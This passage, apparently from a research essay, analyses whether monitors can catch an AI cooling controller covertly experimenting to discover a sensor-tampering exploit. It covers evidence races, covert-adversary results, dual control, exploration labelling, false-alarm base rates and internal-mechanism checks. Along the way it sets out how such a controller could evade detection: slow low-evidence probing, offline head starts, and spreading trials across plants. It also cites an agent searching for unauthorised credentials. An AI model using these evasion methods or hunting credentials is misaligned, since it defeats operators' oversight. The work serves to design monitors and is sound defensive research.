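If the return channel stays open, each trial gives the controller some evidence about the effect and the monitor some evidence of a search. We can treat this as a race. The monitor also has to distinguish between two hypotheses, a search and normal operation, so it needs the same 4.5 nats as the controller for a 1% chance of error.

Suppose each trial gives the controller 0.005 nats and the monitor 0.001. To reach 4.5 nats, the controller needs 900 trials and the monitor needs 4,500. At one trial every 30 seconds, that takes the controller 7.5 hours and the monitor 37.5. When the controller finishes, the monitor has only 0.9 nats, which multiplies the odds of a search by about 2.5, for example from 1 to 1,000 to about 1 to 400. No operator would disable a cooling controller on that basis.

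The monitor is faster on average if it gains more evidence per trial than the controller. But evidence accumulates unevenly, so the side that is faster on average can still finish second. The next table assumes the search lasts exactly 900 trials, the noise is Gaussian, and the alarm goes off as soon as the monitor's total reaches 4.5 nats.

| Monitor's evidence per trial (nats) | Trials needed on average | Chance of an alarm within 900 trials |
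|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4,500 | 0.6% |
| 0.0025 | 1,800 | 21% |
| 0.005 | 900 | 62% |
| 0.01 | 450 | 92% |
| 0.02 | 225 | over 99% |

At twice the controller's rate, the monitor would still miss about one search in twelve.

Assuming that the controller and the monitor need the same amount of evidence also favors the monitor. In the earlier made-up example, the controller would start using the trick after about 1.85 nats, or 370 trials. Operators who start with odds of 1 to 1,000 and want to be at least 50% sure before they switch to the backup need ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. To reach that in 370 trials, the monitor would have to gather about 0.019 nats per trial, almost four times the controller's rate.

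A monitor that logs the full command could easily detect a search sooner than one that logs only the average fan speed. Suppose a certain switching pattern appears in one of every 10,000 steps in normal operation but in half the steps of a search. A single appearance provides ln(0.5/0.0001), or 8.5 nats, of evidence for a search. A monitor that logs only the average fan speed would record no evidence from the same event. The engineers' choice of what to log therefore largely determines how quickly the monitor can detect a search. However, a new tuning routine could use the same rare pattern for an innocent reason.

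Better logging won't always let the monitor detect the experiments in time, because the controller can still confirm a two-degree shift in one trial. A controller that runs 500 similar plants and pools its readings could also spread 900 trials across them, running about two at each. Even at 0.01 nats per trial, a monitor confined to one plant would collect only 0.02 nats, so the engineers would have to pool their logs as well.

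Information theorists have studied a closely related problem. *Covert Online Decision Making* (Chang and Bloch, 2023) models an agent that probes a system and receives one output while a watcher receives another. If the agent has to stay unnoticed, its evidence grows only with the square root of the time available, so twice the evidence takes four times as long. *Covert Bayesian Quickest Change Detection* (2026) similarly finds that staying hidden limits the total amount of probing. These results favour the monitor only if probing changes the monitor's data.

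An adversary may also be able to delay detection. Normally, demanding fewer false alarms makes detection only a little slower, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the average time operators require between false alarms. Ramtin (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, shows that an adversary who knows this requirement can make the delay grow in proportion to it. Operators therefore have a reason to keep the alarm's settings from the agent.

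### Intruders who have to learn the plant first

Control theorists have worked on a similar problem, in which an intruder takes over the link between a controller and a plant but does not know how the plant behaves. Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, begin with a plant that has a single state variable:

xₖ₊₁ = a·xₖ + uₖ + wₖ.

Here x is the state, u is the control input and w is random noise. The defender knows a exactly, but the intruder does not. At first the intruder only watches x and u to estimate a. It then takes control of the plant and sends the defender false readings based on its estimate, â.

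The defender uses a residual monitor, which checks that the average squared difference between reported and predicted readings equals the variance of the noise. Khojasteh and colleagues prove that after the takeover this average exceeds the noise variance by (â − a)² times the average square of the false readings. In a long enough test, the defender therefore catches the intruder unless the estimate â is close to a.

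In one of their simulations, a was 1 and the test would miss any intruder whose estimate of a was off by less than about 0.31. Their theorem sets an upper limit on the test's chance of detecting an intruder who uses least squares, a standard method of estimation. With the simulation's settings, that limit is about 78% if the intruder has watched for 20 steps, 19% after 50 and 2% after 100.

Rangi, Khojasteh and Franceschetti (2020), in *Learning-based attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, extend the analysis to any test that the defender might use. For a plant with one state variable, each step after the takeover gives the defender

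(â − a)² × (average square of the false readings) / (2 × noise variance)

nats of evidence. Suppose the estimate is off by 0.1 and the false readings are as large as the noise. The defender then gains 0.005 nats per step and needs about 920 steps to collect 4.6 nats. If the intruder halves its error, the defender needs four times as long. But halving the error typically takes the intruder four times as much data. The time it can stay undetected after the takeover therefore grows roughly in proportion to the time it spent learning, which is what Rangi and colleagues prove for a wide class of learning methods.

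In Rangi and colleagues' simulation, the intruder succeeded less often when the controller added random variation to its commands, because the variation made the readings larger and so magnified the effect of the intruder's error. Adding the variation also uses energy, and halving the detection time doubles their lower bound on that energy. Khojasteh and colleagues caution that strong random variation can help some intruders learn faster. Rangi and colleagues call the false-alarm rate of their simulated test negligible, but with an 800-step window and their tolerance, noise alone would trigger it about once in every 20 windows.

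The defender in both models knows the plant perfectly. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) studies a defender who, like the intruder, has to learn. This defender estimates how much future reward to expect from each action in each state, and raises an alarm if the average discrepancy between those estimates and its experience is too large. Detection without false alarms is guaranteed only if the discrepancy caused by the intruder's errors is more than 2(1 + γ) times the defender's own error, where γ is the weight on future reward. In the paper's simulation γ was 0.4, so the discrepancy had to be more than 2.8 times the defender's error. If the intruder is active only half the time, the average discrepancy halves, and the defender's error must also be halved for the guarantee to hold.

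Rani and Franceschetti also prove that the defender's learning time must grow in proportion to the intruder's. They ran 1,000 simulated attacks for each combination of learning times, and a straight line separated the combinations where the defender usually succeeded from those where it usually failed. For the cooling plant, this suggests that a monitor trained on a few hours of data would do poorly against a controller that has been learning for months.

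In all three studies, though, the intruder learns by watching. In Rangi and colleagues' proof, the defender's evidence is exactly zero until the takeover. Their detectors catch an intruder using what it has learned, much as a residual monitor does, but would give no warning while it is still learning.

The intruder can learn this way only because someone else keeps changing how the plant runs. In *Covert System Identification Under Timing Constraints*, Mattos, Sobreira and colleagues (2026) held a real industrial motor at a constant 1,500 revolutions per minute. With no variation to learn from, the simulated intruder had to change the speed itself. Its first probes moved the setpoint by at most 7.5 revolutions per minute, or 0.5%. They scored 88 times the alarm threshold on average, and the monitor detected them in all five runs. Mattos and colleagues conclude that on a steady plant, an intruder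 would have to get its first model from prior knowledge, offline measurements or routine changes of speed.

These probes were obvious even though the threshold was very loose. Mattos and colleagues had set it at 340, the highest score seen in normal operation, including start-up, when the motor briefly overshoots its target speed. Leaving out start-up would have lowered it to about 2. The lower threshold would have mattered in later rounds, when the intruder had a model and could disguise most of each probe's effect in the reported speed. Probes of 1% and 2% then scored 119 and 134 on average, so the monitor missed them, but the lower threshold would probably have caught them. However, a monitor with the lower threshold has to be switched off, or use a separate setting, after every restart.

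The first round of this experiment is the best evidence here that active probing can be visible. But the monitor tracked the motor's speed, which the probes changed. If the intruder had tested switching patterns at a constant speed, the monitor might have recorded nothing unusual.

### Experiments that never enter the log

An agent may do much of its learning where the plant's monitor can't observe it. *Reinforcement Learning Testbed for Power-Consumption Optimization* (Moriyama, De Magistris and colleagues, 2018) describes a cooling controller trained by trial and error in a simulated data centre, where it did 22% better than the simulator's built-in controller. A real plant's log would contain none of those trials. Practice in many simulators could also teach a controller to search efficiently, so that it needs fewer trials on site, even to find effects that the simulators omit.

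Other people's experiments can be as useful to an agent as its own. Luo and colleagues trained their commercial cooling controller on logs recorded before it took over. *A Secure Learning Control Strategy via Dynamic Camouflaging for Unknown Dynamical Systems* (2021) treats the operator's exploration phase as the time when a plant is most vulnerable, because the operator is deliberately making the data as informative as possible. An eavesdropper who obtains that data can build an accurate model of the plant without sending any commands.

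Whatever an agent learns in these ways gives it a head start on the monitor. If it arrives with 3 of the 4.5 nats it needs, it can finish in 300 trials instead of 900. A monitor that gains 0.01 nats per trial would then raise the alarm in time in only about 37% of searches, compared with 92% without the head start. To estimate the head start, engineers would need records of the agent's training data and any test equipment it had used, and the plant's log does not contain those records.

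## How can a monitor tell information-gathering from ordinary work?

Even if the log records every test at the cooling plant, the monitor still has to recognize each one as a test. Fans change speed all day for ordinary reasons, and the fourth premise requires the monitor to pick out the changes the controller made to learn something. One approach is to compare what the controller gives up by taking an action with everything it could gain, including knowledge. This requires a way to measure the value of that knowledge.

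### What is an observation worth?

The value of information has a general formula. Let U be the agent's payoff, a its action and o an observation that it could make first. Then

value of information = E_o[max_a E(U | a, o)] − max_a E(U | a).

In the first term, the agent sees o before it chooses, and in the second it chooses without looking.

The *expected information gain* ignores payoffs and measures only how much the observation reduces uncertainty. If θ is the unknown fact and H(θ) = −Σ p(θ) ln p(θ) is its entropy, then

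expected information gain = H(θ) − E_o[H(θ | o)].

The two can differ a lot. In the made-up example from the first section, a decisive test of the coupling has these values:

| Agent's belief that the coupling is real | Expected information gain (nats) | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.20 | 4.5 |
| 25% | 0.56 | 22.5 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 15 |
| 95% | 0.20 | 1.5 |

An agent that puts the probability of the coupling at 95% gains as much information from the test as one that puts it at 5%, but the information is worth only a third as much. Information gain peaks at 50%, where the agent is least certain about the coupling, while the value of information peaks at 25%, where the agent is least certain what to do.

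A monitor that used only information gain would react even when the controller learned something useless, such as how noisy a spare sensor is. The value of information better predicts what an agent would make sacrifices to learn, but calculating it requires a description of the agent's goals and beliefs.

### One command can do two jobs

Control theorists have long asked how much performance a controller should give up to learn about the process it controls. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) traces the question to A. A. Feldbaum, who observed that the controller of an uncertain process must both steer it and disturb it enough to learn how it responds. He called this *dual control*.

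In *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976) showed how to approximate the expected cost of a command as the sum of three parts. The deterministic part is the cost if the controller's estimates were right. The caution part is the cost from uncertainty that the command cannot reduce but can magnify, such as when the controller drives a fan hard without knowing its strength. The probing part is the cost from uncertainty that will remain when the controller makes later decisions, and a command that produces informative data lowers this part. The controller picks the command with the lowest total.

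Their example has a single state, x, which the controller tries to keep near zero for two steps:

x(k+1) = 0.7·x(k) + b·u(k) + 3.5 + noise.

The controller knows everything except the noise and b, which determines how strongly its input u affects the system. In one case, its best guess for b is −0.5, with a variance of 0.5. A controller that treated this guess as certain would choose a first input of 2.53. Caution favours a smaller input and probing a larger one, and the method that weighs all three parts chose 1.33. Bar-Shalom and Tse found by simulation that the true optimum was 1.63. A monitor would see an unusually small input and have no reason to suspect probing.

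In another case, the best guess for b is zero. A controller that ignores the value of learning applies no input, because it expects none to help, so it learns nothing about b. Its average cost is 24.10. The best first input, 1.67, lowers the average cost to 17.60. It adds about 1.0 to the cost of the first step but saves about 7.5 in the second, because the controller then has a much better idea which way to push.

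Probing outweighed caution in only this one of the seven cases. In the other six, the controller already learned something about b through ordinary control. A monitor should therefore expect deliberate probing mainly where routine commands would reveal little.

Bar-Shalom and Tse proved that, for linear dynamics and quadratic costs, a controller can treat its estimates as certain if and only if its commands do not affect how uncertain those estimates are. A linear plant model with known coefficients and constant sensor noise would meet this condition, so under that model probing would have no value and would be unexplained. But if a sensor became noisier at high airflow, the controller would have a legitimate reason to slow a fan to get a better reading. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* analyzes such cases.

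In most other cases, engineers have to approximate the value of probing. *Probabilistic control*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls the exact dual controller intractable and describes an approximation that the institute's researchers applied to building control in simulation. Exact results exist for narrower problems. *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* (2025) gives an explicit solution for a restricted class of systems. *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson, 2026) separates the effect of learning from the rest of the future cost in a one-variable model.

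### A score for unexplained cost

Dual control suggests a way to score each command. No published monitor appears to use the following score, which is an inference from that theory:

score = C − B − V.

C is the extra energy use and wear that the command causes, B is its extra benefit to the cooling task, and V is the extra value of the information it produces. We calculate all three from the verified world model, relative to the command that an ordinary optimizer would have sent. If the score stays positive, the controller keeps using extra energy and causing extra wear for a reason that the model does not account for.

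Suppose the controller switches a 10-kilowatt fan between 60% and 80% of full speed every 30 seconds. A steady 70% would move the same amount of air. A fan's power rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so the switching fan averages 3.64 kilowatts, while a steady one would draw 3.43. At 20p per kilowatt-hour, the switching costs an extra 4.2p an hour. It doesn't improve the cooling, so B is zero.

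The switching might still be worthwhile as a test for a clogged filter. Suppose that, under the model, the filter has a 10% chance of being clogged. Adjusting the settings would save 40p if it is and waste 10p if it is not. Without a test, the controller would leave the settings alone, because adjusting them would lose 5p on average. With a decisive test, it could adjust them only if the filter is clogged, so the test is worth 0.1 × 40p, or 4p. If an hour of switching settles the question, the score for that hour is 4.2 − 0 − 4, or 0.2p, which is close enough to zero to ignore.

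If the controller keeps switching for four more hours, V falls to zero, because switching no longer gives the model new information about the filter. The score is then 4.2p an hour, and the total after five hours is 17p. That is tiny compared with the electricity for a floor that draws a megawatt, which costs about £200 an hour. But fluctuations on the meter don't affect the score, because the monitor calculates it from the commands and the model.

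The monitor should not let earlier savings offset later losses, because a controller that had run the plant unusually well could then experiment without the losses showing up in the total. A standard remedy is to reset the running total of losses to zero whenever it becomes negative.

The score has the same main weakness as the departure from the efficient plan in the previous section. If the world model treats all switching patterns alike, trying twelve of them scores zero. Engineers could add the drive's electrical losses to C, which should be much easier than modelling the coupling. Twelve tests that used an extra 5 watt-hours would then score 0.1p in total. That total would stand out only if routine commands almost never scored above zero.

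A positive score can also have an innocent cause. The controller might have learned that pulsing a fan breaks up a pocket of hot air that the model omits, or it might be badly tuned and waste power. The log may help distinguish bad tuning from a search, because a search should end once the controller has the information it was looking for. If engineers underestimate V, legitimate tuning will look suspicious, and if they overestimate it, they will excuse a real search.

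### Labelling exploration from the outside

Researchers in machine learning and neuroscience label exploration without calculating its value. We can consider how each of their methods would handle an agent looking for an exploit, although they did not design the methods for that purpose. Suppose the controller keeps a fan at constant speed and runs one new switching pattern for 36 steps, about the minimum needed to detect a 0.05-degree shift.

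A simple measure is the entropy of the agent's choices, which is high when it acts randomly and low when it always does the same thing. *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes a debugging tool that uses entropy to check agents that learn from reward. The tool reads the agent's actions, rewards and network weights during training and warns the developer if, for example, the entropy rises unexpectedly or the agent keeps repeating itself. In tests on 11 faulty programs, it diagnosed real faults in 83% of cases, and 15 practitioners found 3.6 times as many faults with it as by hand. But these faults were mistakes in the developers' programs, and none of the agents was hiding an experiment.

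Entropy is best at detecting random exploration. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this from directed exploration, in which the agent uses what it has learned to choose informative actions. A directed search can be completely predictable. For example, a controller that tries twelve patterns in a fixed order has zero entropy at every step. A monitor could still catch this by analyzing the twelve logged commands together, since their entropy is ln 12, or 2.48 nats. But 36 repeats of a single pattern have zero entropy even when analyzed together.

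Novelty measures, which give a high score to a command or state that has rarely occurred before, do better on this example. Like the log of rare patterns in the previous section, they would flag the new pattern at once, but they would also flag a new tuning routine. Designers also have to choose which variables to measure, as Baker and colleagues found with their hide-and-seek agents.

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they want to know whether an animal is exploring. They often use a *hidden Markov model*, which assumes that the animal switches between modes that nobody can observe directly. The model in *Sex differences in learning from exploration* assumes that an animal picks each of N options with probability 1/N in the explore mode and always picks the same option in an exploit mode. The researchers fit the model to the sequence of choices alone, then use it to label each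 choice as exploring or exploiting. *Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks* applies the same labels to computational models as well as people, so engineers could probably apply them to a controller.

The method would label a sweep through twelve patterns as exploration but the 36 repeats as exploitation. Three choices of the same pattern in a row are 12³, or 1,728, times as likely in that pattern's exploit mode as in the explore mode. The model represents exploration as varied choices, but an experimenter with a noisy sensor has to repeat the same test many times.

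Guo, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Advantage Actor-Critic with Reasoner*, label actions by their consequences. Their agents play Super Mario Bros. For each action, the researchers calculate a gain, which combines the reward with the change in the agent's own estimate of its prospects. They also measure how much the screen changed. An action counts as high on either measure if it at least matches the average of a random sample of recent actions. This gives four labels:

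| | Large change on screen | Small change on screen |
|---|---|---|
| High gain | Breakout | Self-improvement |
| Low gain | Prospect | Hovering |

They then train a separate network, the Reasoner, to predict the label from the difference between two successive frames.

Guo and colleagues intend "Prospect" to include exploration and preparation for later rewards. But when the game-playing algorithm explored more, the share of "Breakout" labels fell and the share of "Hovering" labels, used for routine or idle actions, rose. The 36 trials at the cooling plant would also count as hovering, since they would bring little reward and barely change any temperature. Because the training labels come from a formula, even a Reasoner that predicted them perfectly would not provide independent evidence of the agent's purpose.

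The timing of exploration may be more informative. Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues (2021), in *When Should Agents Explore?*, built agents that switch between an exploit mode, which pursues reward, and an explore mode, which acts at random or seeks novelty. In one version, the agent starts exploring when its expectations turn out to be wrong. Leaving out the discount on later rewards, it calculates

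D = |value it expected k steps ago − reward received since − value it expects now|.

If the agent expected 100, has received 30 and now expects another 50, D is the difference between 100 and 80, or 20. The agent explores when D exceeds a threshold, which is adjusted automatically to keep the rate of switching near a target. On seven Atari games, agents that switched modes within an episode did better overall than agents that mixed in single exploratory steps or kept one mode for a whole episode.

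A monitor that could read the controller's value estimates could also calculate D. If a burst of unusual commands comes just after a large D, the controller may be responding to unexpected behavior in the plant, though that behavior might have been the first accidental sign of the coupling. A burst with no large D before it is harder to explain as ordinary work.

### Working back to a purpose

A more ambitious monitor would infer what the agent is trying to learn. *Inverse Active Sensing* (2020) tries to infer an agent's preferences and strategy from its behaviour as it gathers observations and makes a decision. It needs a probabilistic description of the decision problem and assumes that the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. At the cooling plant, engineers could use such a method to estimate how much weight the controller gives to a clogged filter. They could not infer that it was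 testing the coupling, because their description of the problem would not include the coupling. At best, they would notice that no plausible preferences explained its tests.

Designers can also work out in advance what an agent has reason to find out. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) draw the agent's situation as a diagram, with arrows from causes to effects and special nodes for the agent's decision and its reward. A variable has value of information if seeing it before deciding would raise the highest reward the agent could expect. They prove that a diagram allows a variable to have this value exactly when the variable could still carry information about a reward that the decision affects, given the decision and everything else the agent observes. In their diagram of a system that predicts students' grades, a student's high school affects the quality of her education,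 so the system has a reason to look at it, but it has no reason to look at gender, which has no effect on grades in the diagram.

A diagram of the cooling plant that omits the coupling would fail in the same way as the specification against any incentive to learn. If an engineer adds a possible arrow from the drive to the temperature reading, a controller rewarded for low readings has an obvious reason to learn about the coupling. But so does an honest controller that cares only about the true temperature. When a sensor reads 24°C, the aisle may be at 24°C, or it may be at 26°C while a drive lowers the reading by two degrees. Knowing about the coupling would help the controller tell which.

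The diagram can therefore show that an agent has no reason to learn something, but it can't show whether a reason is good or bad. The theorem applies to a single decision, although engineers can sometimes reduce a series of decisions to one by fixing the later choices in advance.

People seem able to recognize some experiments without any formal model. Croom, Zhou and Firestone (2023), in *Seeing and understanding epistemic actions*, filmed volunteers shaking a closed box to find out either how many objects it held or what shape they were. Other people then watched pairs of silent videos and judged which video showed which goal. They were right 76.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a later experiment, the box held the same 20 small cubes in both rounds, so observers could not rely on differences in the contents, and accuracy was still 63.7%. Observers could also identify the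 goals of volunteers who had guessed the contents wrongly.

That study compared one learning goal with another, but a flag for probing has to separate learning from doing. Croom, Zhou and Firestone (2024), in *Learning or doing?*, tested this with 216 videos. Some volunteers shook the box to learn about its contents, and others to shuffle them, make them collide or make them jump. The 100 observers could tell learning from doing, even when the researchers had not told them which actions to expect. *Learning looks different from doing* reports four experiments with similar findings.

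The amount of detail a monitor sees can also matter. In *Inferring epistemic intention in simulated physical microworlds*, Droop and Bramley (2022) showed 110 adults recordings of players moving objects in a simulated world. Each player was trying to find either the force between two objects or their relative masses. Observers recognized a search for the force more easily, and seeing the player's fine movements seemed to help them recognize a search for the masses. This gives engineers another reason to log a controller's full commands instead of averages.

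These results are encouraging, but they come from favourable conditions. The volunteers had no reason to hide what they were doing, and the observers already understood boxes, whereas few people have comparable intuitions about the switching patterns of a fan drive. An accuracy of 64% or even 76% would also be far too low for an alarm that had to classify thousands of mostly innocent commands.

### If exploring and reward-seeking are the same thing

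All of these methods would have a serious problem if exploration were simply part of seeking reward. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, present the best evidence for this view. They trained a three-billion-parameter language model to maximize reward, with no bonus for novelty or uncertainty. In one task, it repeatedly chose among three slot machines whose unknown odds stayed the same for a block of rounds and then changed.

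When blocks averaged 30 rounds, the model scored 0.70 on a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect knowledge scores 1. Thompson sampling, an exploration method from the 1930s, scored 0.61, and a method that mixes in random choices scored 0.50. The model had learned to try unfamiliar machines because doing so led to higher rewards later in the block. Its score fell to 0.04 when the odds changed after every round, and to about zero when the researchers cut its memory from 1,024 tokens (units of text) to 32.

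More surprisingly, the model still explored the slot machines when the training objective counted only the current round's reward and so gave no credit for learning. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the model's predictions vary almost randomly with the contents of its memory, which leads it to try different machines much as Thompson sampling would. Looking ahead mattered more in a second task, a small maze with holes in the floor, where the score fell from 0.67 to 0.41 when the objective ignored later rounds.

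The model did not do all of the exploring itself in these experiments, because the researchers trained it on records of random play and filled its memory with random play before each test. They also measured exploration mainly through the reward it brought. Despite these limitations, their conclusion agrees with control theory. Simpkins, de Callafon and Todorov point out in *Optimal trade-off between exploration and exploitation* that minimizing a single cost function can in principle produce both exploratory and ordinary actions. Raisbeck, Allen and Lee go further in *Agent Spaces* (2021) and argue that the usual concept of exploration is not well defined outside finite problems.

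This is a serious objection to any monitor that looks for a separate exploration term in the agent's objective. It is a weaker objection to the unexplained-cost score, which does not assume that the agent has two goals. Bar-Shalom and Tse also start with a single cost, then split it using a model of the process. A monitor can split the cost the same way using the verified model, whatever the agent's objective. Even the exploration without foresight could raise the score, if trying an unfamiliar option had a higher cost than the verified model could account for.

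The objection again applies in full when one action both does the job and gives the agent information, as in the six cases where ordinary control revealed b. Such an action can score zero or less, and a monitor cannot tell from the command alone whether the controller was also seeking the information.

Rentschler and Roberts found that exploration collapsed when the model had too little memory, so engineers might regularly clear the controller's memory as a precaution. Clearing it every hour would interrupt the 7.5-hour search for a shift of 0.01 degrees, but the 18-minute search for a shift of 0.05 degrees could still finish. The engineers would also have to stop the controller from storing notes elsewhere, and the controller would adapt less well to the plant.

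### Looking inside the agent

Two controllers can send the same command for different reasons, so engineers might have to examine how each one arrived at it. Exploration has internal signs in animals. *A One-Shot Shift from Explore to Exploit in Monkey Prefrontal Cortex* reports recordings of 254 brain cells in two monkeys, some of which responded differently when the animals were exploring. *Pupil size predicts exploration through critical slowing in prefrontal dynamics* links pupil size to exploration as labeled by a hidden Markov model. Engineers could look for similar signals in a neural network, but to know what to look for they would need examples of both tuning and information-gathering. They have plenty of examples of tuning, but none of a search for an effect that nobody has thought of.

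In *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group, considers an approach that would not need examples of the bad case. The approach is for AI systems that choose actions by predicting what the sensors will show. Such a system might predict a good temperature reading because the aisle will be cool, or because a fan drive will disturb the sensor. If these predictions come from different mechanisms inside the system, a monitor could learn what the normal mechanism looks like and raise an alarm when a good prediction comes from something else. Engineers might extend the idea to probing by checking whether the controller's reason for varying a fan resembles its usual reasons.

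This works only if a monitor can tell the mechanisms apart, and ARC illustrates the difficulty with prime numbers. Fermat's test for whether n is prime picks a smaller number a, divides aⁿ by n and checks that the remainder is a. Every prime passes. Most other numbers fail for some choice of a, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, always pass. One is 561, which equals 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 2, 10 and 16, the numbers one below its factors, all happen to divide 560. A system that had learned only Fermat's test would perform the same calculation for 561 as for a prime. A monitor might be unable to distinguish the two cases from that calculation, even though 561 and primes pass for different reasons.

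Better tests than Fermat's exist. Dividing 2²⁸⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, but dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves 67. So 67 squared also leaves 1, which shows that 561 is not prime, because only the remainders 1 and 560 could have that property if it were. But there is no obvious way to derive this check automatically from Fermat's test, and mathematicians had no such test until the 1970s.

ARC knows of no two clearly different mechanisms that are impossible to tell apart efficiently. Still, it estimates only about a 20% chance that some precise version of the claim "different mechanisms are always distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

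One of ARC's fallback plans resembles the argument for a probing flag. Engineers would first make the sensors so robust that no agent could tamper with them by accident, then inspect the part of the system that proposes actions to see whether it was trying to tamper. ARC considers the second step the main obstacle, because a system that can predict success without distinguishing the mechanisms behind it may also be able to propose successful plans without distinguishing them. A cooling controller of that kind could choose the sensor trick just because its predicted readings are good, and nothing inside the controller would mark that setting as tampering.

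## How many false alarms would a probing flag raise, and what should follow one?

A monitor that recognizes most searches from the outside could still be useless. Searches are rare and ordinary commands are extremely common, so even a small error rate on ordinary commands can produce more false alarms than operators can handle. How many they can tolerate depends on what they have to do about each one.

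### Rare searches among common commands

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) examines this problem for computer break-ins. It starts with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because roughly 100 healthy people test positive for every ill person who does. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring how rare the disease is.

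For a probing flag, the same reasoning gives

P(search | alarm) = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f).

Here p is the share of events that belong to a search, d is the share of those events that the flag detects, and f is the share of ordinary events that it flags by mistake.

Suppose a group of cooling plants has 350 fans and valves, and each receives a command every 30 seconds, for a total of about a million commands a day. Suppose also that one command every ten days is a precursor, a test that will lead to an exploit, and that the flag detects 90% of precursors and wrongly flags 1% of other commands. The operators would then get about 10,000 false alarms a day and a true one about every 11 days, or 111,000 false alarms for each true one. Perfect detection would hardly help, since a true alarm would still come only every ten days. At 90% detection, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about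 one in 11 million for half of the alarms to be true.

In Axelsson's example, a small computer network produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, it could flag only one in 100,000 harmless records if two-thirds of its alarms were to be real. If it flagged one in 1,000, only 2% of its alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would bother to respond. He notes that security specialists have long considered daytime the best time to get round a burglar alarm, because the guards are used to false alarms during working hours.

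Anthropic uses automated monitors to find flaws in the environments where it trains its Claude models. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

### Counting flags over a whole shift

A search often takes many trials, so the monitor can judge commands together. Suppose it divides the commands to each fan or valve into eight-hour shifts of 960 commands, which makes 1,050 shifts a day across the group. It can then count how often the flag trips in each shift. If it raised an alarm every time a single command tripped the flag, a 1% error rate would cause false alarms in almost every shift.

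An ordinary shift would trip the flag 9.6 times on average. Even if the flag were much worse at recognizing a search and tripped on only 5% of the trials, a shift spent entirely on searching would trip it 48 times on average. An alarm set at 25 trips in a shift would catch over 99.9% of these searches and give a false alarm about once every six weeks.

This result depends on the innocent flags being independent, which they probably aren't. A single tuning routine could trip the flag dozens of times in a row. If one shift in 100 contains such a routine, the operators would again get about ten false alarms a day. The monitor is also slow to raise an alarm. If each trial has a 5% chance of tripping the flag, it would need about 500 trials, or just over four hours, to reach a count of 25. A search of 36 trials would trip the flag only about twice, so it would go unnoticed.

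Requiring two signals to agree also reduces false alarms. If each signal detects 90% of precursors and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary commands, and their errors are independent, the pair detects 81% of precursors and wrongly flags 0.01% of ordinary commands. The table below compares these methods, assuming one precursor or one shift-long search every ten days.

| Method | False alarms | True alarms | False alarms per true one |
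|---|---|---|---|
| One signal, each command | 10,000 a day | One every 11 days | 111,000 |
| Two independent signals, each command | 100 a day | One every 12 days | 1,200 |
| Count over a shift, no tuning | One every six weeks | One every 10 days | 0.2 |
| Count over a shift, tuning in 1% of shifts | About 10 a day | One every 10 days | 105 |

Real signals are seldom independent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier decides whether each risky action may go ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier's first check, a quick filter, wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of a small set of real dangerous ones. A second check looked more carefully at whatever the first had flagged. Together, they blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of the dangerous ones. Both checks read the same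 transcript with almost the same instructions, so they could easily make the same mistakes. At 0.4%, a million ordinary commands a day would still produce 4,000 false alarms.

For a cooling plant, a command log and an unexplained-cost score would probably make the same mistakes too, because an unusual tuning routine would trigger both. The engineers' maintenance schedule would be a better second signal because it comes from a different source and could explain the routine.

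### Who else probes?

In some workplaces, harmless probing is most of the job. Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard is a specification that lets AI agents operate laboratory and factory equipment. During testing, Claude adjusted a laser, checked through a camera how the beam had moved, and adjusted it again. It then wrote a script to align the laser automatically. QuEra, a quantum computing company, used the standard to have an agent develop a controller for lasers that must stay at a very precise frequency. A flag that reacted to any series of small changes followed by measurements would go off throughout this work.

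Debugging looks similar to probing, because an engineer or agent who doesn't know why a machine has failed changes one thing at a time and observes the result. Sometimes it also turns into something worse. In one of Anthropic's examples for auto mode, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials it could use. The first steps of that search might have been ordinary troubleshooting, and a monitor would have had to decide when the search stopped being troubleshooting.

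Safety engineers may even want a verified system to probe. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes agents that keep improving their world models while a verifier rechecks their safety. If the safety margin becomes too small, the verifier can direct the agent to explore the critical regions or collect more data. In one example, a warehouse delivery robot finds a rarely used shortcut. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the model has no data on the forklifts that drive there. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified until there is enough data.

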